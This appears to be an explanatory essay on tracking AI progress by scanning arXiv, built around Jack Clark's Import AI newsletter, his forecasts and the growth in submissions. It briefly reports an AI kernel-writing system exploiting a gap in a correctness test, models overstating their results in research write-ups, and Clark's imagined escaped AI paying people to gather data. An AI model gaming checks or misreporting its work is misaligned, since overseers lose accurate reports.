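# Daily arXiv scanning as a way to track AI progress: Jack Clark's Import AI and its variants

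## What is daily arXiv scanning, and how does Jack Clark practise it?

Daily arXiv scanning is the habit of going through each day's new papers on arXiv, a free online server where scientists post their research. The reader skims titles and abstracts and picks out the few papers worth reading in full. Many scientists do this to keep up with their own specialty. In artificial intelligence (AI), some people do it to track how fast the whole field is moving, and they look for evidence in work the press seldom covers, such as papers from small university groups or institutes outside the United States. The best-known of these readers is Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who has written the weekly newsletter Import AI since 2016.

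### How a paper reaches the daily listing

The physicist Paul Ginsparg started arXiv (pronounced "archive") in 1991 so that colleagues could exchange papers before journals printed them. Such papers, called preprints, become public before peer review, and some never go through it.

To post a paper on arXiv, an author uploads the text with a title and an abstract and chooses a subject category. Most AI work goes into cs.AI (artificial intelligence in general), cs.LG (machine learning), cs.CL (language) and cs.CV (computer vision). A newcomer usually needs an endorsement from someone who already posts in the field. Moderators then check that the submission is scholarly and in the right category, and they can move, hold or reject it. They do not referee it, so nobody at arXiv reruns the experiments or checks the proofs.

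Papers submitted to arXiv by 2 p.m. US Eastern time normally appear at 8 p.m. the same day, unless the moderators hold them. Those submitted by Friday's deadline appear on Sunday evening, and those submitted between Friday afternoon and Monday afternoon appear on Monday, so each category has five listings a week. In quantum physics, a regular reader may go through about fifty titles and abstracts a day and read at least the introductions of papers relevant to their own work.

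Every listing has separate sections for new papers, revised versions of old ones, and cross-lists, which are papers shown in more than one category. A paper on training language models might have cs.CL as its main category and also appear under cs.LG and cs.AI, because people who read only those lists would want to see it. Someone who reads all three lists will see it three times, and adding up the three lists will overstate how much research came out that day.

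AI results usually appear on arXiv well before any journal publishes them, and often no journal ever does. The field's main venues are conferences with fixed deadlines. NeurIPS, one of the largest, typically takes submissions in May, announces decisions in September and meets in December, so people can read a preprint posted at submission about half a year before the conference. Posting early also puts a public date on an idea that a rival group may be about to publish. AI papers become outdated quickly, too. A test of current models loses much of its interest once newer ones are out, which can easily happen during review. But a person scanning the listing sees the first version of a paper, including any mistakes a referee might later have caught.

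### From the newsroom to Import AI

Clark came to this literature as a journalist. On the newsletter's page, he describes himself as formerly "the world's only distributed systems reporter", at the technology news site The Register, and then the world's only neural network reporter, at Bloomberg. In June 2026, he told the hosts of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast that his reading began with two years of printing AI papers on Bloomberg's printers and graphing their results (The Transcript Desk, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*). He also noticed that the papers all relied on Nvidia chips and pitched a story about it, which never ran.

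One of the hosts, Joe Weisenthal, still had a message that Clark sent him on August 2, 2016. In it Clark confirmed that he was leaving Bloomberg, would spend a couple of months studying AI properly, and would then do something outside journalism, because AI was "more important than anything else". The story of the printouts was told from memory ten years later, but this message shows that Clark already held that view in 2016. He later became policy director at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, where his title in mid-2026 was head of Public Benefit.

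Import AI started in the same year as that message. Its stated aim is to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people. Clark believes that if more people can see what is going on, societies will build what they need to stay stable while the technology changes them, but he does not test this hope in the newsletter. The biography on his website puts the readership at 70,000 people a week, but it also still lists him as Anthropic's head of policy, so the figure may be out of date too.

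Import AI's readers include people who shape how others see AI. The journalist Ezra Klein called it one of his key reads for following the field when he introduced Clark on his podcast. The technology show Hard Fork rebroadcast that episode as *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026).

Jacob's Research Journal (2026), a personal blog, sorted fifty issues of Import AI from March 2025 to April 2026 by theme. Cybersecurity and dual-use technology came up in 24 of them. Chinese AI and decentralised training (training one model on computers in many places) each came up in 15. Another reader might sort the issues differently, but these results fit the newsletter's reputation for looking beyond American labs.

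### From paper to newsletter item

Clark (2026) described his method in a lecture at the University of Oxford, which he published that May in *Import AI 458*. He calls the newsletter his main hobby outside work. He reads research papers and works hard to understand them. Once he feels he understands one, he writes a summary and a note on why it matters. An issue consists of several of these and a short piece of science fiction, in which he explores where the technologies might lead.

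This account starts after Clark has chosen his papers. He says much less about the scanning itself, which means narrowing a listing of hundreds of titles to a few papers. In the lecture he says the newsletter holds his "intuition" and his "taste", and those are probably the right words for a way of choosing that he has never reduced to rules.

In *Import AI 480*, Clark wrote that he had begun to find it helpful to ask of each paper how an AI would use it, much as one might ask how an intelligence agency would. He was discussing a Meta paper about Tactus, a thin knitted glove with sensors that record how a hand grips and moves objects, which is data engineers want for training robots. Clark imagined an AI system that had escaped human control and was paying people to wear the gloves, both to get physical work done and to collect the data. He added that he was not endorsing this future.

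An item in the issue before that one, number 479, shows all the parts of the format. It opens with a blunt headline, to the effect that language models are very bad at tasks where speed counts, and a one-line teaser. Clark then describes what the researchers made, a benchmark called Realtime-Bench. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. This one has 50 tasks, 30 on websites and 20 in games, and in all of them a late action can spoil the result. The next paragraph covers who did the work, naming four American universities, the chip company Nvidia and a firm called Steadyworks.

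In the middle of the item, Clark explains how the test works. An agent that has to buy a ticket must notice whether the sale has opened, stop thinking when the sale is about to close, and choose when to act. The researchers ran the models under three kinds of clock. With a wall clock, the world moves on while the model thinks. With a paused clock, the world stops while the model thinks, which shows what the model could do if time did not matter. The third clock advances by a fixed amount for each token, or fragment of text, that the model produces, so long reasoning uses up time however fast the hardware is.

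Clark gives the results in three sentences. With the clock running, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 36% of the tasks. With the clock paused, models set to reason at length came closer to 70% or even 80%. Under "Why this matters", Clark writes that the low scores identify the kind of work that people cannot yet expect AI agents to do well. The item ends with links to the leaderboard and the arXiv paper. In two minutes, a reader can learn about the gap between 36% and 70% and get a fair idea of what causes it.

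Other items rely more on Clark's note about why the paper matters. *Import AI 482* led with AscendGYM, a benchmark from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute in China that measures how well AI models can speed up kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. Kernels are the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a chip. American export controls keep the best Western chips from Chinese organisations, so faster kernels on Huawei hardware are valuable to them. Clark gives the models' ranking (Anthropic's Opus 5 first, then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, then the Chinese GLM-5.3) but no scores. He argues that such tools are an ingredient for self-improving AI systems in China, and a way to narrow the gap that the export controls are meant to maintain. A general news desk would pass over a paper like this, and daily scanning is meant to find such papers. But the strategic interpretation is Clark's own, and readers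 have to follow the link to learn how large the speed-ups were.

He does say when some of his claims are guesses. Later in the same issue he describes a dataset from researchers in Nanjing and Hong Kong, with 105,263 samples for training drones to recognise other drones in the air. He suspects it is of little use to armed forces compared with what the war in Ukraine may be producing, but says he is "speculating wildly". He also has a stake in the rankings he reports, since his company makes some of the models.

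Some items in the newsletter come from outside arXiv. Of the four research and industry items in issue 482, three link to arXiv papers and the fourth covers the launch of a start-up. In issue 480, two link to arXiv papers and two come from companies' own websites. One of those arXiv papers is a 2016 NASA study on building industry on the moon, so Clark almost certainly didn't find it among that week's new papers.

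### How often he reads

Clark publishes *Import AI* almost every week. In *Import AI 387*, he apologised for a short issue and explained that he would rather publish weekly than save up material for longer, less frequent issues. By late 2026 he had reached number 482, an average of about 46 issues a year. Klein, in the conversation that Hard Fork rebroadcast, spoke of him following AI systems "week on week on week". The newsletter also relies on arXiv. Recent issues open with a greeting that describes it as running on arXiv, cappuccinos and feedback from readers.

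It is unclear from Clark's descriptions of his work whether he scans arXiv daily. He could produce the same newsletter by reading the listings for half an hour every morning or in one long session at the weekend. Klein's phrase also refers to weeks. The word "daily" fits arXiv's posting schedule, and the habits of some of its readers, better than anything Clark has said publicly about his own.

### The spreadsheet behind the AI Index

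The graphs that Clark began at Bloomberg led to his work on the AI Index, a Stanford University project that publishes an annual report on the state of AI. In the Oxford lecture he recalls a spreadsheet in which he collected published scores on three kinds of task: Atari video games, which researchers used to test systems that learn by trial and error; ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs used to compare image-recognition software; and machine translation. When he ran into some academics who were planning to chart AI progress, he realised that he had already made the graphs they had in mind, and he became a co-founder of their project, the AI Index. His biography dates his part in it from 2017 to 2024.

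Clark stresses that such graphs are slow to make. Making one means reading a stack of papers to find a measurement they share, then using the caveats in each paper to decide which numbers are meaningful. ImageNet was an easy case because an annual contest held the conditions fixed. Entrants had five guesses at the label of each picture, and the best entry's error rate fell from about 26% in 2011 to under 4% in 2015. Atari was harder because researchers often reported an average over dozens of games, and a system that scored far above human level in a few of them could have a high average while failing at others. Someone who copied the headline figures without reading the papers would have drawn a curve that was too smooth and overstated progress.

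Clark says this labour is also why the academics took him seriously. He had no research record in the field, and the graphs were "proof of work" because nobody could have made them without spending a very long time on the papers. In 2026 he has AI systems draw such graphs from his archive in minutes, so a finished graph is weaker evidence of its maker's diligence than it was in 2017.

### His case for writing it up

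Clark could have compiled the spreadsheet without publishing anything. He has argued separately for writing publicly about what one reads, most directly in a 2019 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*. He was then policy director at OpenAI, and he and two colleagues recorded the conversation on the day the company announced its language model GPT-2. Before recommending newsletters, he acknowledged that he was biased because he wrote one.

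The argument is partly that summarising AI for a particular audience lets writers calibrate their own thinking, generates evidence, and wins them friends among the people they may later want to work with. It also rests on readers' needs, since politicians' staff in every country Clark had visited had told him they needed more to read on AI and AI policy.

In the same conversation, Clark traces that need to how technology companies deal with government. They usually send someone who knows policy and relies on a technical colleague at head office, so neither is as well informed as they could be. Clark called himself a translator and estimated that conversations with officials took up perhaps half of his work. He had found that officials do think four or five years ahead but rarely hear a coherent technical description of what those years may bring.

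Clark's evidence for these claims is his own experience, and he presented it only as that. His claim about demand from officials is better supported, because he was repeating what many of them had told him. Writing plausibly improves the writer's judgement, but he gave no example of a view he had corrected because he had to write it down.

He also advised others to choose a narrow subject, and mentioned two new newsletters that had one, on AI in Europe and on AI in India. Import AI itself covers the whole field, so Clark has far more papers to choose from each week than either of those would have had.

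## Does broad scanning reveal trends early?

The argument for reading widely is that new lines of AI research tend to begin in scattered papers that attract little attention. For example, a university group might try an idea on a small model, a company in another country might try something similar, and a third group might publish a test that few people use. None of these papers is news by itself, but a reader who sees all three within a few months may notice that unconnected people are getting the same thing to work, before anyone announces a striking result or settles on a benchmark. Someone who follows only the famous laboratories would see at most one of the papers.

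### Kernels, a trend without a popular benchmark

In *Import AI 455*, an essay from May 2026, Clark works through the example of AI systems that write kernels. A kernel determines how an operation such as matrix multiplication uses a chip's processors and memory, and two kernels that give the same answer can take very different amounts of time. Faster kernels let a company do more training on the chips it already owns and run the finished model more cheaply. A model that writes good kernels therefore helps developers build later models faster.

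Clark wanted to show that AI was getting better at this, but he could not draw a graph. Several kernel benchmarks existed, and none was popular enough to have built up a series of comparable scores. So he listed five items from his own back issues:

- Issue 400 (February 2025): researchers used DeepSeek's models to try to write better kernels for graphics chips.
- Issue 401 (a week later): a system converted code from PyTorch, a common framework for building models, into CUDA code for Nvidia chips.
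- Issue 439 (January 2026): Meta had language models generate kernels for its own infrastructure.
- Issue 444 (February 2026): a system called AscendCraft wrote kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips.
- Issue 448 (March 2026): the makers of CUDA Agent took an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, and trained it further for kernel design.

In thirteen months the work spread from experiments on common chips to a large company's own systems and to Huawei hardware, for which models have much less public code to learn from. Jacob's Research Journal notes that 98.1% of AscendCraft's kernels compiled, but a kernel can compile and still be slow or wrong. Clark reported AscendGYM, the benchmark for speeding up Ascend kernels, in issue 482 in late 2026, about nine months after the first Huawei item.

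Five papers on different chips, with different tasks and baselines, cannot show how fast the field is moving, and Clark offered them only to give a rough sense of its pace. He also warned that writing kernels suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check the answer and time it. But these checks can fail. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced large speed-ups from an AI system that writes kernels, then had to revise its results after outsiders found that the system had exploited a gap in the correctness test.

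Evidence from outside the newsletter suggests that the trend was real. *An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes TTT-Discover, a system that in January 2026 beat the best human versions of a kernel from AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, by more than 15%. The expert engineers who had set the task called the result "legit" and said the system used a strategy similar to that of the best humans but executed it better.

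### How far ahead of the press?

The kernel items do not show how much time a scanner gains, because there was no moment when the general press took notice, as there was with the Chinese company DeepSeek. Clark covered DeepSeek's first general-purpose language models on January 15, 2024, in *Import AI 356*. The larger one had 67 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. It beat Meta's similar-sized Llama 2 on most English tests and all the Chinese ones, but came a distant second to GPT-4 on three other tests. Clark concluded that many teams around the world could now build a language model from start to finish, but he did not single out DeepSeek as a future rival to the American leaders.

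He came much closer to that on December 3, 2024, when he wrote in *Import AI 393* that DeepSeek was probably China's best AI research team for its size. He also noted that it was the first company to publicly match OpenAI's o1, a type of model that reasons at length before answering. Wide press coverage came in the last week of January 2025. On January 27, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and Clark published *Import AI 397* with DeepSeek in its headline. His first item had appeared a year before the newspaper coverage, but the December judgement, the one that mattered, preceded it by about eight weeks.

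Other specialists had also seen it coming. *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the excitement crystallised trends that had been "happening in plain sight". Clark was ahead of the general press, but anyone else who read the papers could have been too.

Clark was further ahead on decentralised training, though more so of the policy debate than of the press. Chips that train a model normally exchange results after every step, so they need to be close together with fast connections. In *DiLoCo*, a preprint dated November 14, 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind had separate groups of chips each train their own copy of a model for many steps before exchanging updates to synchronise the copies. With fewer exchanges, slow connections matter much less. Six days later, Clark began the headline of *Import AI 349* with "Distributed training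 breaks AI policy". In issue 393 he explained that a government can fairly easily track anyone who rents 5,000 advanced chips, but that it is far harder to track people with 100 each, who could now train a model together.

Clark kept reporting small results over the next year. *Import AI 367* covered another Google method in April 2024, and *Import AI 380* covered a 1.3-billion-parameter model from Cambridge and the company Flower Labs in July. When the start-up Nous Research published a short preliminary paper on training over the internet, he wrote that it "could be a big deal, or could be a nothingburger". INTELLECT-1 followed in December. The start-up Prime Intellect had trained this 10-billion-parameter model, ten times the size of earlier attempts, across several countries. Spreading the work around the world had reduced the chips' speed from 43% of their theoretical maximum to 36.2%,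 a loss of about a sixth.

It is harder to date when the press noticed distributed training than when it noticed DeepSeek. But in July 2025, twenty months after issue 349, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) still argued that the subject deserved more space in policy discussions. Clark may also have influenced the trend he was watching. When Prime Intellect launched INTELLECT-1, it cited his observation that nobody had yet trained a model of that size efficiently across the globe.

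Some of the non-American work Clark covers can't be tested this way. In issue 419, he described CrowdTrack, a dataset from Fudan University for following pedestrians through crowded video. He took it as a sign that most video surveillance already works but that tracking several people in a moving crowd is still hard. Issue 450 covered MERLIN, an electronic-warfare model from researchers with links to China's defence sector. Eight months later, in issue 481, Clark reported that LEMMO, from Zhejiang University, had scored 59.3 to MERLIN's 43.5 at recognising radio and radar signals. LEMMO can also propose ways to jam an opponent's signals. A reader of both items knows that two Chinese groups are working on electronic-warfare models and that scores are rising, but whether the reader knows this early depends on what happens next.

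*Import AI*'s coverage of Huawei goes back further. In April 2025, *Import AI 409* covered Pangu Ultra, a large model Huawei trained on 8,192 of its own chips, and Clark linked back to an April 2021 item on the first Pangu.

### Hits, misses and the missing scorecard

Examples picked in late 2026, including the cases above, will be hits because they are chosen with hindsight. Import AI has carried something like 2,000 research items, at about four an issue, so a few would look far-sighted by luck alone. Issue 481 also had an item on CucumberVision, a system that measures cucumbers in greenhouses on cheap computers. Clark included it partly for the accidental poetry of its title and partly because such papers show what applied AI looks like in practice. Nobody will count the item as a miss if the work leads to nothing more.

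Clark's choice of topics also limits which trends he can catch early. Jacob's Research Journal counted the themes in fifty issues and found that cybersecurity came up most often, ahead of Chinese AI and decentralised training. AI that automates AI research came close behind, in 14 issues. The blogger suspects that security ranks so high because its data are the cleanest. Still, the tally suggests that a trend in chip design for Huawei has a good chance of reaching Clark's readers early, much better than a trend outside Clark's interests.

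Dated forecasts are better evidence, because they can turn out to be wrong. In December 2024 Clark guessed that someone would begin a decentralised training run with 30 billion parameters by April 2025. Prime Intellect began INTELLECT-2, with 32 billion parameters, that April, and Clark marked the prediction as confirmed. This was slightly generous, because INTELLECT-1 had been trained from scratch, whereas INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning, a later stage that improves an existing model by trial and error.

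Clark next forecast a decentralised training run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. In issue 480 he identified Covenant's 72-billion-parameter model, which he had covered in March 2026, as the largest decentralised model so far. It may have arrived a few months later than he forecast, or just on time if dated from the start of training, as he had done with INTELLECT-2. He was too cautious about mathematics. According to Jacob's Research Journal, he did not expect AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad until July 2026, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

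Nobody appears to have scored Import AI's record systematically. Clark checks some of his own predictions, but a fair score would have to cover every claim in, say, a year of issues and compare each one with what a reader of ordinary technology news knew at the time.

### The mosaic and the 2028 forecast

The kernel items were part of a larger argument in *Import AI 455*, where Clark describes his method as assembling a "mosaic view" of AI progress from many separate benchmarks. He breaks AI research down into the skills it requires, finds a benchmark or a series of papers for each, and checks whether they all move in the same direction.

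CORE-Bench is a typical example. It tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a research paper's results using the paper's code. The agent has to install the right software, run the code, and find the answers to set questions in the output. In September 2024, the best system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored about 21.5% on the hardest tasks. In December 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 95.5%, and one of the benchmark's creators declared it solved.

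Other tiles in the essay show similar climbs:

| What the test measures | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real faults in software projects (SWE-Bench) | about 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| Competing in data-science contests (MLE-Bench) | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Length of task, in human working time, that models complete half the time | about 30 seconds (2022) | about 12 hours (2026) |
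| Speeding up the training code of a small model (Anthropic's own test) | 2.9 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |

Clark concluded that AI could already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it. He put the probability that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement at 30% by the end of 2027 and at least 60% by the end of 2028. He used his judgement to reach these numbers rather than calculating them from the tiles.

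The step from engineering to research depends on Clark's view that most AI progress comes from scaling up a working system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while rare ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, account for the rest. He gave the earlier date a lower probability because AI had not yet shown much of the creativity behind such ideas. In May 2026 his evidence of that creativity was modest. Mathematicians had tried a Google model on about 700 open problems, and it had produced 13 solutions, one of which they found interesting. By issue 480 Clark was reporting that a research system running a non-public Anthropic model had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the power of quantum computers, which had been open since 2008.

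Clark needed a deliberate review as well as routine scanning to put this forecast together. He said he had spent weeks reading hundreds of sources for the essay. Years of back issues already contained much of the evidence and presumably helped him decide where to look.

The researcher Herbie Bradley disputes the conclusion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, a press account of the essay, he expects models to take over the work of junior researchers but not "research taste and creativity", or the planning of a long research programme. His objection concerns skills the mosaic leaves out, so higher scores on the tests already in it would not address it.

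### Do the flaws cancel out?

Clark wrote that all benchmarks have "idiosyncratic flaws" and that readers should assume he knows the drawbacks of each. He said the trend across all of them is what matters to him.

Averaging scores across tests works only if the flaws are specific to each test. Suppose each score is a model's real ability plus some error. If the errors are unrelated, averaging shrinks them by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of tests, so the average of ten tests is about three times as precise as one test. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that all ten tests share.

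AI benchmarks do seem to share some errors. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to the test. Both problems make models look better than they would be at real work. The three work at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, and gave models tasks from their own jobs. The leading models averaged 65% against the standards Epoch sets for its staff. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summarises a batch of benchmark reviews in which Epoch verified one benchmark, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to decide on four.

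However, a shared flaw distorts a trend less than it distorts individual scores. If benchmarks overstate the ability of every generation of models by the same amount, a rise from 21.5% to 95.5% is still a real rise. The trend becomes misleading if the overstatement grows, for example because companies train harder on benchmark-like tasks each year.

The mosaic also has gaps where nobody has built a test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that AI-research benchmarks, as a group, cover narrow tasks with checkable answers. As a partial remedy, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not a benchmark exists. The ratings are opinions, but they at least make the gaps visible.

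In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested one of those gaps directly for Epoch. They asked two models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen, and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to improve on the starting point. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still fell short of its result. Owen and Bye concluded that AI is far from automating AI research, although progress has been exceptionally fast. They tested only one invention, but it was the kind of work that Clark's tiles cover least.

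### Work that never reaches arXiv

A month later, evidence from inside Anthropic pointed the other way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after the company gave it access to internal data. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

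This is compatible with Epoch's result, because AI can double the pace of a lab staffed by people even if it can't invent a good training method on its own. Clark's forecast is about AI doing the whole job without people.

METR published this evidence on its own website, and Scripps News carried an Associated Press report the same day, so reading preprints gave nobody a head start. METR says Anthropic redacted from the public version most of the evidence that had been most informative for METR's conclusions about risk, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

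Mowshowitz makes a related point about METR's graph. If the graph included only public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise kept its old pace. The faster trend is clear only if the graph also includes models that Anthropic had not released. A mosaic of public scores can therefore already be out of date when someone assembles it.

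Clark writes that his forecast rests mainly on public information, namely papers and released products. But he is a co-founder of Anthropic, and what he sees at work may have guided which papers struck him as important. If so, his inside knowledge probably made the forecast better but also made it weaker evidence for scanning, because an outsider who read the same papers might not have reached it. He also has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will soon do research, since his company sells AI. That is no reason to dismiss the forecast, because readers can check most of its evidence, but two of the examples in the essay are results from Anthropic's own tests.

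Scanning arXiv can't reveal research that labs keep private, such as the work behind Mythos Preview. The model's higher scores were public that spring, but no preprint explained them. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's jump in capability, quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains came from human research and that the details were too sensitive to publish.

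## Can a person still scan arXiv as the number of papers grows?

In September 2016, shortly after Import AI began, arXiv received 9,869 submissions. It received 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's blog. Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, then doubled again in two. October 2026 set another record with 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

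### How long the listings take to read

September 2026 had 22 weekdays, so arXiv received about 1,830 submissions per weekday. Looking at each title for five seconds would take about two and a half hours a day, compared with 37 minutes in September 2016. In early 2022, Scientific American described a small staff and volunteer moderators handling up to 1,200 submissions a day. An average weekday now brings about 50% more than that.

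People who track AI can skip most physics and mathematics papers, so the AI categories matter more to them. MoClaw (2026), a software company, used arXiv's search interface to count 2025 papers and found 46,004 in cs.LG, 45,131 in cs.AI and 23,753 in cs.CL. That is about 440 titles per weekday, or 37 minutes of reading. Someone who followed just those three lists in 2025 had as many titles to read as someone who followed all of arXiv in 2016. Cross-lists inflate this count, but it also omits cs.CV, which MoClaw says would add roughly half as many again.

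| What the reader scans | Titles per weekday | Time at five seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| All of arXiv, September 2016 | 450 | 37 minutes |
| All of arXiv, September 2024 | 980 | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| All of arXiv, September 2026 | 1,830 | 2 hours 33 minutes |
| All of arXiv, October 2026 | 1,920 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| cs.LG, cs.AI and cs.CL, average for 2025 | 440 | 37 minutes |

The three AI lists have grown since then. Submissions to arXiv as a whole rose by about 55% between September 2025 and September 2026. If the AI lists grew at that rate from their 2025 average, they now hold about 680 titles a day and take nearly an hour to scan. This rough guess is probably too low, because Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to cs.AI grew more than sixfold in two years. Gault (2026) applies the sixfold figure to all of computer science, but that can't be right. Computer science had 8,432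 papers in its quietest month of 2025, and six times that is more than arXiv's entire monthly intake. Some of the growth in cs.AI also comes from authors adding that category more often to papers whose main subject is something else.

Readers of the arXiv listings see somewhat fewer papers than the submission figures suggest, because moderators reject some submissions and hold others. arXiv also numbers a paper only when it announces it, so a paper submitted in late September may count as an October paper in the listings. The help page *Availability of submissions* explains both the moderation and the numbering.

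How much a person has to read also depends on which part of the listing they use. arXiv's cs.AI page *Showing new listings for Friday, 20 February 2026* had 260 entries, but only 67 were new submissions. The rest were cross-lists and revised versions. A reader could finish the new submissions in under six minutes, but would miss any paper whose primary category was cs.LG or cs.CL.

Five seconds per paper is only enough time to read the title. Someone who also read one in twenty of the abstracts in a listing of 680, at a minute each, would spend another half an hour before reading any full paper. One person can still scan the AI lists, but it now takes about an hour and a half a day. Scanning all of arXiv has become impractical for anyone with another job.

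### Too many papers, or papers that are harder to judge?

People who complain about the growth of arXiv often mix up two problems. One is overload, which means there are too many papers to look at. The other is noise, which means a title, an abstract or a well-written page is a poorer guide to the quality of the work than it used to be. More time or a shorter list would relieve overload, but noise would remain even if arXiv published only ten papers a day.

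In 2021, before language models could write a passable paper, The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Curse of More* already called "I have too much to read" a very common complaint. The best evidence of what overload does to a field comes from *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), by Johan Chu and James Evans. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects, and compared years when a field was small with years when it was large.

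In large fields, citations went increasingly to papers that were already famous. When electrical and electronic engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 0.1% received 1.5% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 5.7%, and the share going to the less-cited half had fallen from about 44% to just over 20%. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers make sense of new papers by relating them to well-known ones, so they have trouble noticing new ideas that don't fit a familiar line of work.

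Chu and Evans studied citations, which measure what authors use, and a person can notice a paper without citing it. They also can't rule out that fields change in other ways as they grow. But the size of field they describe is relevant. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* show 136,823 computer science papers that year, more than electrical engineering had at its largest in their example. If the pattern holds, good unfamiliar work in AI is now easier to overlook, which makes a broad reader more useful. That reader is under the same pressure, though, and with 680 titles to get through will be tempted to pick out the names they know.

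The evidence on noise is more recent. arXiv's announcement, which Gault quotes, describes more "thin papers of narrow scope", more "salami" papers (several articles sliced from one study), and a marked increase in dense papers written by AI. Both thin and dense papers add to overload, but the dense ones are worse for someone scanning arXiv because they look like serious work, whereas a reader can often spot a thin paper from its title.

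In an interview with Singh (2025), arXiv's founder, Ginsparg, said that for decades moderators could rely on a quick look as a rough substitute for peer review. They could usually tell from the abstract when an author didn't know the field. In papers written by language models, the abstract and even single paragraphs can look reasonable, and a reader finds the flaw only by following the argument. For example, a grand claim in the introduction may be missing from the conclusion. Ginsparg was talking about moderators, who used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day, but a person scanning the listing relies on the same quick look and works many times faster.

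In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Keigo Kusumegi, Ginsparg and colleagues tested whether researchers post more papers after they start using language models. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science). They used a text detector to find each author's first abstract that a language model had probably helped to write, then compared that author's output with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using one. Adopters went on to post about 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN.

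The researchers also measured how complex the writing was. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a journal or at a conference if they were written without a model's help, but less likely if they were written with it. Someone scanning arXiv who favors papers with sophisticated prose may now be choosing the wrong ones.

This study can't prove that the models caused the extra output, because people may start using them when they have more to write up. The detector also misses authors who edit carefully. The data stop in June 2024, before submissions doubled, so the effect on today's listings may be larger.

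Some of its results are good news for readers looking for work from outside the United States. The largest gains in output, 43% to 89% depending on the server, went to authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, for whom writing in English had presumably been a barrier. Polished English was never a fair measure of a Chinese laboratory's research, so a reader who stops relying on it loses a partly misleading clue. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that users of language models cited a wider range of work, including newer and less-cited papers, contrary to the narrowing Chu and Evans describe.

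### What arXiv has done about it

Since October 31, 2025, arXiv has accepted review articles and position papers in computer science only with proof that a journal or conference has accepted them after peer review. This is the rule that matters most to people who follow AI policy and safety. A review article summarises many other papers, and a position paper argues for a view, such as that governments should require certain safety tests. arXiv blamed the large number of low-effort articles written by language models. The rule doesn't apply to ordinary research papers, and the technology news site 404 Media corrected its first report, which made the rule sound much broader.

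Policy and safety researchers write many position papers because much of their work concerns what people should do, which experiments can't settle. Such a paper now has to wait for a conference or journal to accept it, which usually takes months, and longer if it is rejected and has to be submitted elsewhere. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, the July 2025 paper that urged policymakers to pay more attention to the subject, might have been delayed if moderators had classed it as a position paper. People who scan arXiv also see fewer early review papers, which are a quick introduction to an unfamiliar topic.

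SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences and an obvious alternative, also restricted AI papers for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that it turned away papers about AI models and theories of AI's future. It still considered some empirical studies of AI in society. Anyone who tracked AI policy only through preprint servers that winter would have missed much of the debate.

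The rule seems to have done little to reduce overload. The number of computer science papers fell from 13,732 in October 2025 to 11,386 in November, but November had three fewer weekdays. The number per weekday fell by only about 5%, and conference deadlines or the Thanksgiving holiday could account for that.

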